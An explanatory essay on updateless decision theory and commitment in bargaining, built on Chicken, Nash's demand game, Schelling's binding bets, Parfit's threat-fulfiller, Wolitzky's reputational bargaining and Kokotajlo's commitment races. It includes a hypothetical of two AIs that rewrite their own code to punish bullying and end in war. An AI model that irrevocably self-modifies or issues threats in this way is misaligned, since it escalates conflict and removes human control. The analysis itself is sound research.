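# Early and late updatelessness in bargaining: when to commit before knowing the other side

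## Bargaining, commitment and the beliefs a policy is chosen from

In decision theory, an updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from an earlier state of belief, even after it has learned more. A policy is a rule for what the agent will do in each situation it might face. The idea works well in the puzzles it comes from, in which one party predicts another. In bargaining, timing becomes a difficulty because the result depends heavily on which earlier state of belief the agent goes back to, and above all on whether it already knew then what the other side was going to do.

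Economists have long known about part of this problem. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) recounts Thomas Schelling's 1956 argument that a bargainer can force concessions by giving up some of its own freedom of choice, so long as the other side knows about it and believes it. If both sides do this without knowing that the other has, they may end up with demands that cannot both be met. Much of the recent writing comes from people who worry about advanced AI, because a program could bind itself by altering its own code and other programs might be able to read that code. The arguments apply to any agents that can bind themselves and predict one another, and two small games are enough to state them.

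### Two games

In the game of Chicken, two drivers, Alice and Bob, head straight at each other. Each can swerve or dare (drive on). The table below lists Alice's payoff first and Bob's second, with higher numbers being better for that driver.

| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Alice dares | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

An agent's best response is the action that serves it best, given what the others do. If Bob dares, Alice's best response is to swerve, since losing 1 is better than losing 10. If Bob swerves, her best response is to dare. The same holds for Bob, so there are two outcomes in which each driver's action is a best response to the other's. Alice prefers the one in which she dares and Bob swerves, and Bob prefers the reverse.

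Both drivers want to avoid the crash. Moving from the crash to any other cell of the table is a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. No further Pareto improvement is available among the other three cells, because any move between them that helps one driver hurts the other. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, takes this to be the difference between bargaining and ordinary problems of collective action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players is tempted to betray the other, although both do better if neither does. The players can at least agree on which outcome they would like to reach, and a conditional promise ("I cooperate if and only if you do") gets them there if both can make it credible. In Chicken, Alice and Bob would first have to agree on which of the three outcomes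 to promise each other.

Chicken has only two moves, but real negotiators can usually ask for more or less. The demand game, which goes back to a 1953 paper by John Nash, allows for that. Two parties each claim a share of 100 points. If the claims add up to 100 or less, both receive what they claimed; otherwise, both receive nothing. If one claims 60 and the other 40, each gets their claim. If both claim 45, each gets 45 and ten points are wasted. If both claim 60, neither gets anything. Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, ran versions of this game with students in Copenhagen, who could claim any whole number from 0 to 100.

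If Alice knows that Bob will claim 70, and cares only about her own points, her best response is to claim 30. If she knows he will claim 99, her best response is to claim 1. Every pair of claims that adds up to 100 is therefore a pair of best responses, and the rules of the game do not favour an even split over a lopsided one. To get a definite prediction for the case in which neither player sees the other's claim, Poulsen and Roos had to assume that people would settle on 50 each because equal shares stand out.

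Usually neither party knows the other's move for certain, so a choice can be good ex ante, judged by what the party knew when choosing, but bad ex post, judged by how things turned out. Suppose Alice has to choose in Chicken and puts the chance that Bob will dare at 5 percent. Daring is worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45 to her, and swerving is worth 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−1) = −0.05, so daring is the better choice ex ante. If Bob then dares as well, it was the worse choice ex post. The two options break even when she puts the chance at 10 percent, and above that she should swerve. So two drivers can crash and both regret it, although each made a sensible bet. DiGiovanni uses this point to argue against people who expect very capable agents to avoid conflict simply because it is wasteful, since the waste is certain only ex post.

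A commitment is a binding restriction on one's own later choices. Announcing a firm intention does not count, since the speaker can still drop it. According to the philosopher Schwarz, a person who commits in the strict sense turns their future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision. The standard example in Chicken is the driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window, so that an opponent who sees this does best to swerve. An agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure can commit in a much more general way.

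### The coin bet

Updatelessness is easiest to see in a coin bet that involves no bargaining. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask Alice for $100 and give her nothing in return. If it lands tails, they pay her $1,000, but only if she would have paid the $100 on heads. They might find this out by running a copy of her decision procedure and telling it that the coin landed heads. The bet happens once, and Alice understands all the terms.

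Before the toss, a policy of paying on heads is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450 to her, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. She would therefore commit to paying if she could. Suppose she can't, and the coin lands heads. Paying now only loses her $100, because the $1,000 was available only on tails. An updateful agent reasons from what it believes at the moment of action, so it refuses. Because it would refuse on heads, it would also receive nothing on tails, so its policy is worth $0 before the toss instead of $450.

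An updateless agent pays. It needs no commitment device, because it never stopped ranking its policies by the beliefs it held before the toss. Those beliefs are its prior: the beliefs from which an agent ranks its policies, held before some piece of information arrives. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, write the rule as choosing the policy σ for which

U(σ) = Σ p(σ → o) u(o)

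is largest. Here o runs over the possible outcomes, u(o) is how good an outcome is, and p(σ → o) is the probability, by the prior, that the outcome comes about if the agent has policy σ. For the policy of paying, the sum has two terms, the loss of $100 and the gain of $1,000, each with probability one half.

Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect. If the person tossing the coin judges Alice correctly with probability q, paying is worth $500q − $50 and refusing is worth $500(1 − q), so paying is better when q is above 55 percent. Below that, refusing has the higher expected value under the prior, so an updateless Alice refuses.

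An updateless agent still learns. When the coin lands heads, Alice sees it, believes it, and would happily accept a side bet that it landed heads, but she does not let the news change how she ranks her policies. Freezing the prior means only that new information no longer changes the beliefs by which the agent ranks policies. The agent can still react to what it learns in any way the chosen policy allows, and a policy can include any number of such reactions. In Chicken, for example, "Dare, unless the other car turns out to be an ambulance" is a good policy, and an updateless driver who holds it will look carefully at the other car in order to follow it.

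So the agent decides from its prior how its actions will depend on what it learns. For most information, it should let them depend. An agent that chooses its route based on road conditions will arrive sooner than one that ignores them, and nobody can use that against it. The dependence becomes a problem when another party adjusts its own behaviour in response. The person tossing the coin rewards Alice on tails only if she would have paid after seeing heads. In Chicken, an opponent who knows that Alice swerves whenever she learns that they will dare has good reason to dare.

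Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, likens going updateless to making a whole batch of commitments at once. An agent that switches to an updateless procedure settles how it will act in every situation its prior covers, including ones it has barely thought about, whereas a driver who throws out a steering wheel settles only one encounter.

### Early, late and logical time

In the coin bet, the obvious time to freeze the prior is before the toss. Most situations have no such obvious time, partly because an agent can gain information just by thinking, without observing anything. If the bet instead depends on the trillionth digit of pi, with an even digit counting as heads, Alice can treat the digit as a fair coin until she computes it. By her current beliefs, a policy of paying is again worth $450. But if she computes the digit before fixing her policy and finds that it is even,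 she is in the same position as someone who has already seen heads.

The AI researcher Abram Demski turned this into a procedure in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski 2017). It uses a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent runs the program up to some early step f(n) and chooses a policy using the rough beliefs it has by then. It then runs the program on to the much later step n, and the policy determines how it uses the better beliefs. The agent pays up in the pi version of the bet provided the digit was too hard to compute by step f(n). To cover easier digits, it has to stop sooner and choose its policy from beliefs that still allow crazier possibilities. Demski calls this a real trade-off and concedes that the procedure gives no guidance on where to put f(n).

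In bargaining, the point at which an agent stops updating matters mainly because of what the agent knows about its opponents by then. An agent is early updateless if it freezes its prior before learning or working out what its opponents will do, and late updateless if it freezes it afterwards. Both kinds keep to their policies from then on. Macé and colleagues call the viewpoint from which an agent goes updateless "time 0", so early and late updateless agents differ in what they know at time 0. This difference is a matter of degree. Alice may know that Bob likes money and dislikes crashes without knowing how he will drive, and thinking about what he stands to gain will already tell her something about his likely move.

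The order in which players choose their claims is a poor guide to which of them is early. Suppose Alice and Bob will play the demand game. Bob will not think about it until Friday, when he will claim 70, as he does against everyone, without considering who the other player is. Alice knows how Bob reasons, so on Monday she predicts his claim and fixes her own at 30. Alice chose first, but Bob is the early one, because her claim depends on his, and he would have claimed 70 even if she were the kind of person who claims 60.

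Logical time is an ordering in which a decision comes after any decision it takes account of, and in that ordering Bob went first. The phrase comes from a group of researchers around Demski. *Logical Time* (Demski 2018) explains it with a chess player who considers moving a bishop, imagines a game in which the move loses, and leaves the bishop where it is. Her actual game comes logically later than the imagined one because her choice on the board depends on how the imagined game went. Demski means the notion as an aid to intuition and asks readers not to take it too seriously. It does have a toy model, in which a machine proves theorems in order of proof length, shortest first, and a fact's place in logical time is the point at which the machine reaches it.

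In an example from Macé and colleagues, a predictor plays Chicken against Alice and moves before her by the clock but after her in logical time. Alice sees the predictor's move before making her own, but the predictor has already worked out her whole policy and chosen its move as a best response. If her policy is to do the opposite of whatever she sees, the predictor dares, she swerves, and by the table above she gets −1. If her policy is to dare regardless, the predictor swerves and she gets +1.

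An agent that tries to predict another is trying to be later than it in logical time, so two agents that try to predict each other are competing to be last. Demski notes that this is not always wise, since in Chicken there is a sense in which it is better to be earlier. The resulting problem is a commitment race, in which each party gains by committing before it learns of the other's commitment, so all of them commit sooner than is good for them. Kokotajlo gave the problem its usual name and traced discussion of it back to 2009. Each agent learns about the others along its own timeline, and whether it is "first" or "later" depends on which of their commitments it has learned of when it chooses. Kokotajlo is explicit that these words do not refer to clock time.

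This makes careful thought risky. An agent that keeps thinking about its opponent in order to choose well may work out what the opponent will do before fixing its own policy, and so become late without deciding to. An agent that foresees this has a reason to stop thinking and fix its policy at once, based on whatever beliefs it has at the time.

If an agent freezes its prior early, its opponents may have to adjust to its demand, but it risks holding to a demand that is incompatible with theirs or based on a mistake. Waiting longer lets the agent fit its demand to what it has learned about its opponents, but opponents who foresee this can claim more and leave it with what remains.

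## What committing early gains and waiting forfeits

### The power to bind oneself

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller, who knows this, would sell for anything above $15,000. Both would prefer any price between those figures to no sale. At any such price, at least one of them could concede more and still gain from the deal, so neither has an obvious reason to stop there. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, showed how the buyer can create a reason. He makes a legally enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Buying at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would rather not buy. He shows the seller the contract. She can now either accept $16,000 or keep the house, and she sells unless she is angry enough to refuse out of spite.

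The buyer got his price by using the bet to make some of his own options worse, so that he really would never pay more than $16,000. If he had only told the seller this, without the bet, she would have had no reason to believe him, since he would still have come out $3,000 ahead by paying $17,000.

The driver in Chicken who throws out the steering wheel does the same thing. In the demand game, if one party irrevocably commits to claiming 99 points, the other can only choose between one point and none.

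The bet helps the buyer only if the seller knows about it and can't get it cancelled. If he binds himself in secret, he has only given up flexibility. Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, threatening to sell for $16,000 if he refuses. The third party collects nothing at that price, so he does better to take her money. The buyer might guard against this by betting with so many people that the seller can't afford to find them all.

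Negotiators also have looser ways of committing themselves. Union leaders who want $2 an hour and expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that any negotiator who settles for much less than $2 is incompetent. Management can then see that the leaders would lose their jobs if they gave way. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he thought of the idea in graduate school and then kept seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

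To isolate the effect of timing, Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as binding. The buyer pays $16,000 if he is first to say "$16,000, cross my heart", and $19,000 if the seller first commits to that price. The slower party loses $3,000 by not committing first, and being cleverer or more patient doesn't recover it. If they bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale. Schelling observes that the advantage in such a case may go to the party known to be out of reach. News of the other side's commitment can't arrive in time to stop that party from making its own.

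In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit described a person who has this kind of power in every dealing at once. In Parfit's terms, I threaten you if I say that I will do something unless you comply, and doing it would be worse for both of us. A threat-fulfiller always carries out such threats. Parfit supposes that people can read one another's dispositions and that, apart from carrying out threats, nobody does what they believe will be worse for themselves. The threat-fulfiller will therefore make only threats he expects to work. If he and his neighbours can produce a benefit only by working together, he can announce that he will stay out unless he gets the largest share. They will give it to him, because refusing would leave them worse off.

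Parfit's grimmest case has two people on a desert island, one of whom owns a bomb that could blow it up. By regularly threatening to set it off, he makes the other work for him. His power ends only where his victim's life would stop being worth living, since beyond that point the victim has nothing to gain by obeying. The corresponding limit in the demand game is a split of 99 to 1. (Parfit thought that potential victims could answer by becoming people who ignore threats.)

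Carrying out a failed threat hurts Parfit's threat-fulfiller, much as paying $100 on heads hurts Alice in the coin bet. In both cases, the disposition benefits the agent because others foresee it and act accordingly. But an updateless agent is more selective than the threat-fulfiller, because it commits to carrying out a threat only when it expects, given its prior, to benefit from the commitment.

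### Information that harms its owner

An agent deciding alone can't expect to do worse by waiting to learn more, provided the delay itself does no harm. The statistician I. J. Good proved a version of this in 1967. In the earlier example, Alice puts the chance that Bob will dare at 5 percent, and daring without looking is worth 0.45 to her. If she can see Bob's move first, she dares when he swerves and swerves when he dares, which is worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90, twice as much.

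In general, let p(e) be the probability of making observation e, and let E[u(a) | e] be the expected value of action a given that observation. Then

Σ p(e) maxₐ E[u(a) | e] ≥ maxₐ Σ p(e) E[u(a) | e].

The left side is the value of looking and then choosing the best action for each observation, while the right side is the value of choosing one action for all of them. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that has looked can still take the action it would have chosen without looking.

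The same probabilities p(e) appear on both sides, so the proof assumes that looking does not change the probabilities of what Alice might see. This assumption holds for the weather, which stays the same whether or not Alice reads the forecast, but it fails for Bob. If he knows that Alice will look before she chooses, his best move is to dare. The chance that he dares then rises from 5 percent to 100 percent, and the value of the encounter to Alice falls from 0.90 to −1. Alice is worse off because Bob knows she will have the information, even though she makes no mistake in using it.

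Poulsen and Roos tested whether people understand this. In their version of the demand game, the first mover makes a claim and then the second mover makes hers. Before either claim, the second mover decides irrevocably whether she will see the first mover's claim. The first mover learns her decision before making his claim in the visible treatment, but not in the hidden treatment. Each student played 15 rounds in the same role, with a randomly drawn partner each round, and received one Danish krone for every five points.

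If the players care only about money, the second mover does badly by looking in the visible treatment, because the first mover can claim 99 and expect her to settle for 1. If he knows that she won't look, they are in effect claiming simultaneously, and Poulsen and Roos expected them to settle on 50 each. In the hidden treatment, the first mover doesn't know whether she will look, so her decision can't influence his claim. Good's assumption therefore holds again, and she should look.

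In the visible treatment, fewer than 40 percent of second movers declined to look in the first round, but more than 85 percent declined towards the end. Across all rounds, an average of 70.7 percent declined, compared with 18.2 percent in the hidden treatment. The table gives the average points claimed and earned.

| Treatment and decision | First mover claimed | Second mover claimed | First mover earned | Second mover earned |
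|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, did not look | 49.6 | 50.2 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Visible, looked | 63.3 | 42.8 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| Hidden, did not look | 59.9 | 49.0 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| Hidden, looked | 59.9 | 43.6 | 46.6 | 33.7 |

Second movers who made it known that they would not look earned 15 points more than those who looked. When nobody could see the decision, those who did not look earned 12 points less, because first movers still claimed about 60 and the two sides' claims were incompatible. The students chose whether to look, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the first movers' claims fit the explanation well, since they claimed exactly 50 in nine out of ten cases when they knew the second mover would not look.

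Students learned almost at once to look in the hidden treatment, but took much longer to learn when to avoid looking. Those who had earned well by not looking were more likely to choose not to look again. Poulsen and Roos also ran a treatment in which the first mover made his claim before the second mover decided whether to look at it. This reverses the order in which the two decisions are made, but, as in the hidden treatment, the first mover doesn't know her decision when he makes his claim. Behaviour in the two treatments soon became indistinguishable, as one would expect if the order that matters is which decision takes account of the other.

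The first movers gained almost nothing from facing an informed opponent. They earned 45.9 points when she looked and 46.1 when she did not. Many second movers answered a large claim by asking for more than was left, which left both players with nothing. In a further treatment, where the second mover always saw the claim, about 22 percent of second movers did this when the claim was 65, and 70 percent did when it was 80. At those rates, a first mover earns about 51 points on average by claiming 65 and only 24 by claiming 80. Among these students, moving early brought little more than an even split would have, while the player known to be informed lost a third of her earnings.

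### Threats made in advance and threats that may be empty

In his 1953 paper on the demand game, Nash also had the parties fix their threats before they bargained. Berninghaus and Guth (2003), in *Now or Later?*, compared these early threats with late ones, which a party chooses only after the talks have ended in conflict. A party that waits knows how the talks went, but its choice can have affected them only to the extent that the other side anticipated it. Berninghaus and Guth worked out the equilibrium for every combination of early and late threats in a market shared by two firms, and used the model to derive which timing would emerge instead of assuming one. To their surprise, the result supported Nash's assumption of early threats. However, it comes from a single kind of market, and it concerns what a firm will do if there is no agreement, not a final demand.

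In all these cases the threat or commitment is certain to hold. Real bargainers can seldom prove that they are bound. Wolitzky (2011), in *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, worked out what a commitment is worth when the other side gives it only a small chance of being real. Alice and Bob have to divide a sum that loses value for both of them with each day of delay. Before they start, Alice announces a posture, which is a schedule of demands over time. With probability ε she is then bound to it. Otherwise she can do as she likes, and Bob can't tell which is the case. Wolitzky assumes only that Bob acts sensibly on his beliefs and gives at least probability ε to Alice's keeping to her schedule. Bob may otherwise expect anything of her, including that she will soon give in completely.

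The largest share that Alice can guarantee herself is 1/(1 − ln ε), where ε is the chance that she is committed and ln is the natural logarithm. She can guarantee herself everything if she is certain to be committed, 30 percent if the chance is 1 in 10, 13 percent if it is 1 in 1,000 and 7 percent if it is 1 in a million. The only posture that secures this much is to demand exactly that share at the outset and raise the demand just fast enough to compensate her for the delay. If delay costs 1 percent a day and her chance of being committed is 1 in 10, she asks for 30 percent at first, 50 percent after 50 days and the whole sum after about 120.

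The formula follows from asking how long Bob could sensibly hold out. Call Alice's opening demand u and the rate at which they discount delayed payoffs r, so that at time t she demands ueʳᵗ. Measured in its value at the start, Bob's payoff from accepting at time t is e⁻ʳᵗ − u, which shrinks at the rate re⁻ʳᵗ as he waits. At best, Alice concedes everything, which would be worth u more to him than accepting. So waiting is worthwhile only if he expects her to concede at a rate of at least re⁻ʳᵗ/u.

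Those rates add up to (1 − u)/u by the time Alice's demand has grown to the whole sum. Bob must then believe that the chance of her holding out that long is at most e^(−(1 − u)/u). But he also gives at least probability ε to her never conceding. If u is so small that the bound is below ε, these beliefs contradict each other, so Bob has to accept while there is still something left for him. Whenever he accepts, Alice's payoff is worth u as valued at the start, because her demand has grown enough to offset the delay. The bound equals ε when u = 1/(1 − ln ε).

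A modest demand thus helps Alice in two ways. Bob has less to gain by resisting it, and each day she doesn't concede does more to convince him that she never will. The same posture works if Bob may become committed too, and Alice's guarantee stays close to the original figure as long as the chance of that is small.

These percentages are guaranteed minimums and do not predict how the parties will divide the sum. A guaranteed 30 percent is less than the 50 percent that most of the Copenhagen students settled on when the second mover was known not to look. But a commitment can still be worth something when the other side has little belief in it. Wolitzky connects ε with the observable facts that Schelling discussed, since anything that makes an announcement more credible raises ε.

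### What lateness costs Alice

Macé and colleagues have Alice play Chicken against a perfect predictor, which already knows her whole policy when it moves, so her credibility is not in doubt. Her policy specifies whether she swerves or dares after seeing each of the predictor's two possible moves, which gives her four policies to choose from.

| Alice's policy | Predictor's payoff if it swerves | Predictor's payoff if it dares | What the predictor does | Alice's payoff |
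|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | −1 | −10 | Swerves | +1 |
| Do the opposite of what she sees | −1 | +1 | Dares | −1 |
| Always swerve | 0 | +1 | Dares | −1 |
| Copy what she sees | 0 | −10 | Swerves | 0 |

If Alice freezes her prior before she learns anything about the predictor's move, she ranks the policies by the last column and chooses to always dare. The predictor swerves, so she gets +1 and never has to carry out the part of her policy that has her drive straight at an oncoming car.

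Now suppose she will freeze her prior only after seeing the predictor's move. The predictor can foresee this too, so it dares. By the time Alice chooses a policy, she knows that the predictor is daring. Swerving would give her −1 and daring −10, so the best policy given those beliefs is to swerve. She adopts that policy, keeps to it and gets −1. This is 2 less than if she had committed early, although she made no mistake given what she knew when she chose.

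Alice loses much more by waiting when she plays the demand game against the same kind of predictor. If she cares only about points and commits early, she claims 99 and the predictor takes the remaining point. If she waits to learn its claim, it claims 99 and she takes the remaining point, 98 fewer than she would have got by committing early.

Becoming updateless late does not undo such a loss. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo describes agents that choose purely by expected consequences as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone they expect to give in, and they give in to any credible threat, however it arose. In the comments, he added that updateless agents have both traits too. If an agent's prior already includes someone's commitment to a demand, yielding to the demand is the best policy according to that prior.

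Suppose Alice goes updateless on Monday. By then she knows that Bob has bound himself to claim 70, and she expects Carol to predict her claim and take what is left. Her best policy is to claim 30 against Bob and 99 against Carol. Committing to this policy strengthens her position against Carol, but because her frozen prior already includes Bob's commitment, it only makes her concession to him permanent.

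Alice can end up committing late just by thinking, without anyone telling her about Bob's commitment. Suppose Bob has left his bargaining to a program, and Alice has a copy of its code. The program predicts whether she will work out its claim before she fixes her own. If she will, it claims 99; otherwise, it predicts her claim and takes the remainder. Alice could fix a claim of 60 without finishing her study of the code, and the program would claim 40. If she traces the code through to the end first, she finds that it claims 99, and her best response is to claim 1.

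Kokotajlo considers this the more dangerous form of the problem. He argues that agents who can predict one another's reasoning are in effect watching one another think. They can't bluff, and each is under constant pressure to commit before thinking further.

### When the other side can see, and when it gives way

Alice has an advantage over the perfect predictor only because it knows her policy. An ordinary opponent may not notice it. Suppose Bob recognises with probability q that Alice will always dare, in which case he swerves. Otherwise he assumes she will yield, and he dares. Her policy is then worth q − 10(1 − q), while yielding whenever he dares would get her −1. Always daring is better only if q is above 9/11, about 82 percent. If Bob notices her commitment three times out of four, she gets −1.75, which is worse than having no commitment. Macé and colleagues accordingly attribute the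 advantage to agents who are *known* to be updateless.

For Alice's commitment to work, Bob must also adapt to what he notices. The second movers in Copenhagen who saw a claim of 80 understood it, but most still refused to take 20. Wolitzky's guarantee likewise depends on the opponent accepting once holding out no longer makes sense. If Bob dares regardless of what he learns about Alice, her commitment only causes the crash.

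An opponent might defend himself against a commitment by refusing to notice it, as one reader of Kokotajlo's post objected. In Chicken, a driver can wear a blindfold in case the other driver throws away her steering wheel to make him swerve. He can't see whether she still has a wheel, so she gains nothing by throwing it away. If both wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to remove the wheel. The reader also suggested adding a laser scanner that beeps if the other car swerves, which would restore the information that helps avoid a crash while still hiding the missing wheel.

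Kokotajlo granted that communication complicates matters where agents have to see each other's commitments, but he doubted that the blindfold ends the commitment race. A driver with a blindfold and a scanner can still lose to one with only a blindfold, so the better equipment depends on what the other driver has chosen. If both believe the other probably has a scanner, both may go without one and refuse to swerve. The reader answered that the scanner only adds information, and that going without it helps only if the other driver knows it is missing. The reader added that where agents simulate each other instead of watching, either can cut off communication by not running the simulation.

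Kokotajlo replied that if Alice declines to simulate Bob, she can't see him, but he can still see her, and that is what makes her commitments effective. He concluded that putting on a blindfold is much like making a commitment, because the blindfolded driver binds himself to act on his prior, hoping that others will notice and adjust.

The Copenhagen results support Kokotajlo on this point. A second mover who blindfolded herself by declining to look benefited only when the first mover could see that she had. Even then she got an even split, much less than a successful commitment to a high claim would have got her. In Chicken a blindfold is even weaker. If both drivers wear one and neither can tell the roles apart, the stable outcome is for each to dare one time in ten. They then crash in one encounter out of a hundred, and each expects −0.1. This payoff is far better than the −1 of a driver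 who is known to yield, and far worse than the +1 of a driver whose commitment the other has seen.

A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), builds on the idea that an agent protects itself from being threatened into giving up everything if it makes its own commitments before reading anyone else's. The post concedes that this risks a commitment race and compares the choice to a game of Chicken.

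Updatelessness can protect a second mover as a blindfold would, while still letting her see the first mover's claim. If she had frozen her prior, she could look at his claim and still claim 50, so long as he knew that she would. She is protected because her claim does not depend on his, and a blindfold is only a crude way to ensure that.

Perhaps a late agent could act as if it had committed early. Another reader of Kokotajlo's post described updatelessness as the power to travel back in logical time. On this view, Alice doesn't need to bind herself while she is young and ignorant. When somebody threatens her, she asks what she would have committed to if she had thought about this kind of situation in advance, with the intelligence she has now, and she does that. This works in the coin bet, where Alice can pay on heads even if she had never thought of such a bet before the toss.

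Kokotajlo replied that in bargaining it is hard to say what the imagined earlier Alice knows. Alice's present intelligence includes much of what she has learned, such as how common threats of this kind are. Suppose Bob claims 70 and she tries to set that knowledge aside. If she still remembers that people in Bob's trade always claim 70, her earlier self would have planned to claim 30, so she gains nothing. If she sets aside everything she has learned about how opponents behave, her earlier self may well settle on 99, having forgotten that people often walk away from such offers. Kokotajlo had seen several ways to decide which knowledge to set aside, but as he recalled, none of them solved the problem.

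The reader who proposed this acknowledged that it also makes an agent less transparent, which can be a serious disadvantage. Anyone can see that a steering wheel is gone, but a driver who plans to work out at the last moment what her earlier self would have wanted looks like any other driver until then. To be deterred, Bob would have to predict the result of a calculation that Alice has not yet done. The perfect predictor can do that, so against it her method works as well as an early commitment. A Bob who can't predict the result dares, and if Alice then does what her earlier self would have wanted, she gets −10, where an ordinary late agent would have got −1.

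## How early commitments collide

An early commitment helps Alice when Bob adjusts to it, but he won't adjust if he has also committed early. If each fixes a policy before learning the other's, the policies may be incompatible, and neither will be free to give way when they find out.

### Two sensible bets

When Alice was 95 percent sure that Bob would swerve, her expected payoff was 0.45 for daring and −0.05 for swerving, so she did better to dare. If Bob knows as little about her as she does about him, and is just as sure that she will swerve, they both dare and each gets −10.

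Neither of them reasoned badly. People who are justifiably 95 percent sure of something are still wrong one time in 20, and here both were wrong at once. Given their beliefs, both would even have turned down a binding agreement to swerve, since that was worth 0 to each of them and the gamble was worth 0.45. DiGiovanni points to this gap between ex ante and ex post judgement. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* describes a related puzzle about war. Fighting is costly, so war is wasteful at least ex post, and formal theorists have been trying since the mid-1990s to explain why bargaining still fails.

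The crash requires some ignorance. If Alice knew Bob was 95 percent sure she would swerve, she could work out that he would dare, and she would swerve. But an early updateless agent deliberately keeps such knowledge out of its decision.

If a driver loses c points in a crash, daring is better than swerving only when the chance that the other driver will swerve is above 1 − 1/c. This threshold is 0.9 for the original loss of 10 points, 0.99 for a loss of 100 and 0.999 for a loss of 1,000. A worse crash therefore makes drivers more careful, but it also gives each of them a better reason to expect the other to swerve.

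DiGiovanni describes collective action problems as posed by nature and bargaining problems as posed by other agents. Better technology for making and checking promises would help both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Chicken it could give both drivers a more reliable way to commit to not swerving, and they would crash if both used it.

### Players who each reason as if they moved first

Two philosophers argued about a version of this crash in the early 1990s. Suppose a player judges each move by how well it would do if the opponent had correctly foreseen it and chosen the best reply. In Chicken, the best reply to daring is to swerve, which gives the player +1, and the best reply to swerving is to dare, which gives the player −1. So the player dares, as if moving first, although both players move at the same time.

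Game theorists usually assume that a rational player's opponent will have anticipated whatever the player concludes. McClennen argued in *The Theory of Rationality for Ideal Games* (1992) that this assumption would justify choosing as if one moved first. Because choosing this way is plainly foolish, he rejected the assumption. In *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992), Gibbard agreed that it is foolish, since two drivers who think this way die in a head-on crash. But he denied that the assumption leads to this way of choosing.

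Gibbard's argument depends on distinguishing two meanings of "if I dare, he will expect me to dare". A driver may reasonably believe that if she is in fact going to dare, her opponent has foreseen it. It does not follow that if she *were* to dare, he *would* have foreseen it and swerved. Gibbard compares her to someone who has won prizes of $58 and $67 and can collect them only by marking the right total on a multiple-choice test. The winner is good at arithmetic, so he can say before adding that if he is going to conclude $130, the total is $130. But he can't make the total $130 by marking that answer. The total is $125 whatever he marks, so he would collect nothing if he marked $130.

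Write r(X) for the opponent's best reply to a strategy X, and u for the player's payoff. The standard requirement on a rational strategy X is that, for every alternative Y,

u(X, r(X)) ≥ u(Y, r(X)).

The foolish requirement, which Gibbard calls "silly", replaces the right side of the standard requirement with u(Y, r(Y)), as if the opponent would adjust to every change of plan. In Chicken, only daring meets the foolish requirement, while both daring and swerving meet the standard one, because each is the best answer to the opponent's best reply to it.

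But against the perfect predictor, Alice was right to choose by the "silly" requirement, because the predictor would have moved differently if her policy had been different. The same calculation is foolish when the opponent's move doesn't depend on hers. When two agents both commit early, each counts on the other's move depending on its own, but each has deliberately kept its own move from depending on the other's. DiGiovanni asks why anyone who isn't fitting in with others' demands should expect others to fit in with theirs.

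Even agents that can read each other's code may fail to predict each other. Gibbard imagines two robots playing ampeh, a game from Ghana in which two girls each jump onto one foot, one trying to match the other's foot and the other trying not to. Each robot can see the other's program. If each could predict the other in time, one would ensure a match and the other would ensure a mismatch, which is impossible. So at least one must fail to predict the other before it has to jump. Gibbard concludes that no algorithm is ideally powerful, because for each one there is another that could predict it.

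### Committing before understanding the other side

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo compares the pressure to commit early with the centipede game, in which two players take turns either stopping the game or letting it continue. The pot grows every time they continue, but whoever stops takes the larger share. Both would like a long game, but each wants to stop it just before the other does.

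Suppose Alice and Bob would understand each other well enough after ten weeks to agree on an even split of 100 points. If Alice can get 70 by committing in week nine, she won't wait for week ten. Bob foresees this and prefers to commit in week eight. Each keeps having the same reason to commit before the other, so the date moves earlier until neither knows enough to choose a demand the other could accept.

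Kokotajlo's main example shows how agents with defensive intentions can still collide. Two AIs think about game theory, and each alters itself to resist and severely punish anyone who bullies it. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution allows as bullying. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and are locked into all-out war.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are rules for picking one of the outcomes two parties could achieve together. The Nash solution picks the outcome with the largest product of the two parties' gains over having no agreement. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum gains and makes that fraction as large as possible. A party's maximum gain is the most it could gain without leaving the other worse off than with no agreement.

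Suppose Alice and Bob have to divide 100 acres, and both get nothing if they disagree. Each acre is worth one point to Alice. Bob gets two points per acre but has no use for more than 50 acres. If Alice gets x points, Bob can get at most 100 points when x is 50 or less, and at most 200 − 2x when x is more than 50. On a graph, this frontier is flat from (0, 100) to (50, 100) and then falls in a straight line to (100, 0).

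Along the sloping part, the product of their gains is x(200 − 2x), which is largest at x = 50. Along the flat part, the product grows as x rises towards 50. The Nash solution is therefore (50, 100), which gives each 50 acres. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most they could get, which is 100 points for both, so they get equal points. Setting x = 200 − 2x gives about 66.7 points each, and Alice gets two thirds of the land.

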